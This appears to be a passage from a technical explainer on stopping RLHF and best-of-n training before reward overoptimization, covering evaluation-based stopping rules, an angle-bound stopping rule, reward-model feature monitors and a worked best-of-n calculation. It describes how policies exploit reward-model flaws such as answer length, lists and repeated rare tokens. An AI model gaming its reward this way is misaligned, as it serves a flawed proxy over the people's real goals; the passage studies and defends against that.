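The researchers tested the rule on simulated RLHF runs. In 60% of them, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, which they call healthy, the score kept rising apart from random noise. The rule's inputs didn't include which group a run belonged to.

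| Rule for stopping | Stopped runs that were declining runs | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive drops in evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| 65% of the way through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The first column is the rule's precision and the last is its false-positive rate. Both are excellent for the rule based on evaluation scores, but the simulation made the task fairly easy because each declining run had a single peak followed by a substantial fall, and the noise was independent between evaluations. Precision fell to 91.3% when the standard deviation of the noise was raised to 0.05, and to 81.1% when it was raised to 0.12. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on records of real training runs.

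The result for stopping at a fixed point also suggests a problem with length monitors. If answers lengthen at about the same rate in healthy and declining runs, stopping at a fixed length is much like stopping at a fixed time, and it would stop many healthy runs along with the declining ones. A test of a length monitor therefore has to include runs in which true reward never falls, to show whether length behaves differently in them.

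The evaluation rule can't act before the peak. Without noise, the first drop comes after the peak, and the second comes one interval later. With the default interval of 15% of the run, the rule therefore stops training more than 15% of the run after the peak. This wastes computing time but doesn't harm the final policy much, because the system has kept the best version. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with less than 1% when evaluating every 30%.

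A developer with a cheap and reliable gold reward has little need for a length monitor. The reason to use one is that good evaluation is often expensive. Moskovitz and colleagues describe one approach, collecting fresh human ratings throughout training and stopping when the ratings decline, as simple but expensive.

### Stopping on a bound

If developers know in advance how inaccurate the proxy reward can be, they can stop training before true reward peaks without evaluating anything during the run. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves this for small decision problems, such as finding a way across a grid.

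In these problems a reward is a list of numbers, one for each action in each situation. A policy can also be written as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the policy's total reward. Rewards and changes in policy are then vectors in the same space, so we can measure the angle between the proxy reward and the true one. This angle is zero when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

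Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, and training moves the policy in a direction at angle φ to the proxy reward. The proxy reward rises as long as φ is below 90°. The true reward could be up to θ further away from the direction of movement, so it might fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°. The developer can work out φ from the training run, because the proxy reward rises at a fraction cos φ of its fastest possible rate per unit of distance. The rule is to stop when

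cos φ < sin θ

If θ is 30°, the run stops once the proxy reward is rising at less than half the fastest possible rate. If θ is 10°, it continues until the reward is rising at 17% of the fastest possible rate.

At first, training can move the policy straight toward higher proxy reward. The policy then has to turn when it reaches a limit, because no action can have a probability below zero. Each turn increases φ, so further movement raises proxy reward by less and less. If θ is less than 90°, true reward can fall only after one of these turns.

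Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 situations. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were similar.

The rule gives up so much reward because it protects against every true reward within the angle θ, including the least favourable one. In most experiments, it stopped the run even though no fall was coming. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the real angle is larger than the assumed bound, the rule no longer protects against a fall, and the result can be as bad as without it.

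Applying this to a language model would require a bound on the angle across all possible answers, nearly all of which are nonsense that no policy would write. Reward models can score meaningless text highly, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists repeated rare tokens among the ways to exploit them. The angle could therefore be very large even if the reward model judged sensible answers well, in which case the rule would stop the run almost immediately.

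### Naming the features in advance

A feature monitor also has to track the right features. Eisenstein and colleagues chose theirs only after training, which was too late for a warning, and they could not have predicted from the preference data that lists would become more common in responses.

Searching the reward model itself is more promising. Before training any policy, a developer could run a search like Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's, which tested candidate features on a Skywork reward model. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into many features, could supply candidates that nobody had thought of.

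But a policy won't necessarily exploit a feature just because the reward model overvalues it. Triple spaces between words earned extra reward in that search, yet a policy that never writes them won't learn to use them, because training can only make an answer more common if the policy already produces it occasionally. The features to monitor therefore depend on the starting policy, which may be one reason why the features that grew differed so much between tasks.

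A few features can explain much of the preference data. On Singhal's three datasets, always choosing the longer answer achieved between 44% and 50% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. On WebGPT, for example, this rule was 5.7 points more accurate than guessing, compared with 11.5 points for the reward model. Length might not predict the turning point equally well, because the preference data consist mostly of ordinary answers, while the turning point depends on how the reward model scores answers that are rare in those data.

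Monitoring a long list of features is also difficult because some of them will always be growing, even in healthy runs. Each feature would need its own threshold, and if the thresholds depend on each other, the developer couldn't set them one at a time.

### A test using best-of-n

For best-of-n, a developer can calculate the turning point in advance from a set of answers with gold scores, because best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* includes HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the best strength of selection.

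The calculation itself is short. Draw N answers to a prompt and sort them from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. Write gᵢ for the gold score of the answer in position i. Averaging over every possible group of n answers from the set, the expected gold score of best-of-n is

Σ gᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. The fraction is the chance that answer i has the highest proxy reward in its group. Suppose five answers have gold scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 in order of proxy reward, so the reward model's favourite is a poor one. The formula then gives

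| n | Expected gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.30 |

and the best choice is n = 2. In practice, the developer would average these curves over many prompts. A set of N answers per prompt gives no information about larger n, and the method doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which can make answers common that would never appear in the set.

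This calculation uses gold scores rather than features, but with little extra work it can test whether length predicts the turning point. A researcher would use one set of prompts to estimate the average gold score at each answer length. On a second set, they would replace each answer's gold score with the average for its length and recalculate the curve. If length is a good predictor, this curve should peak at about the same n as the curve from the real gold scores.

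The length curve would probably peak too early, because it leaves out any improvement among answers of the same length. In the one-feature model, this means stopping at a/b and ignoring 1/(bc). The distance between the two peaks would measure the error from monitoring length alone. Repeating the test with several reward models would show whether that error is consistent enough to correct for.
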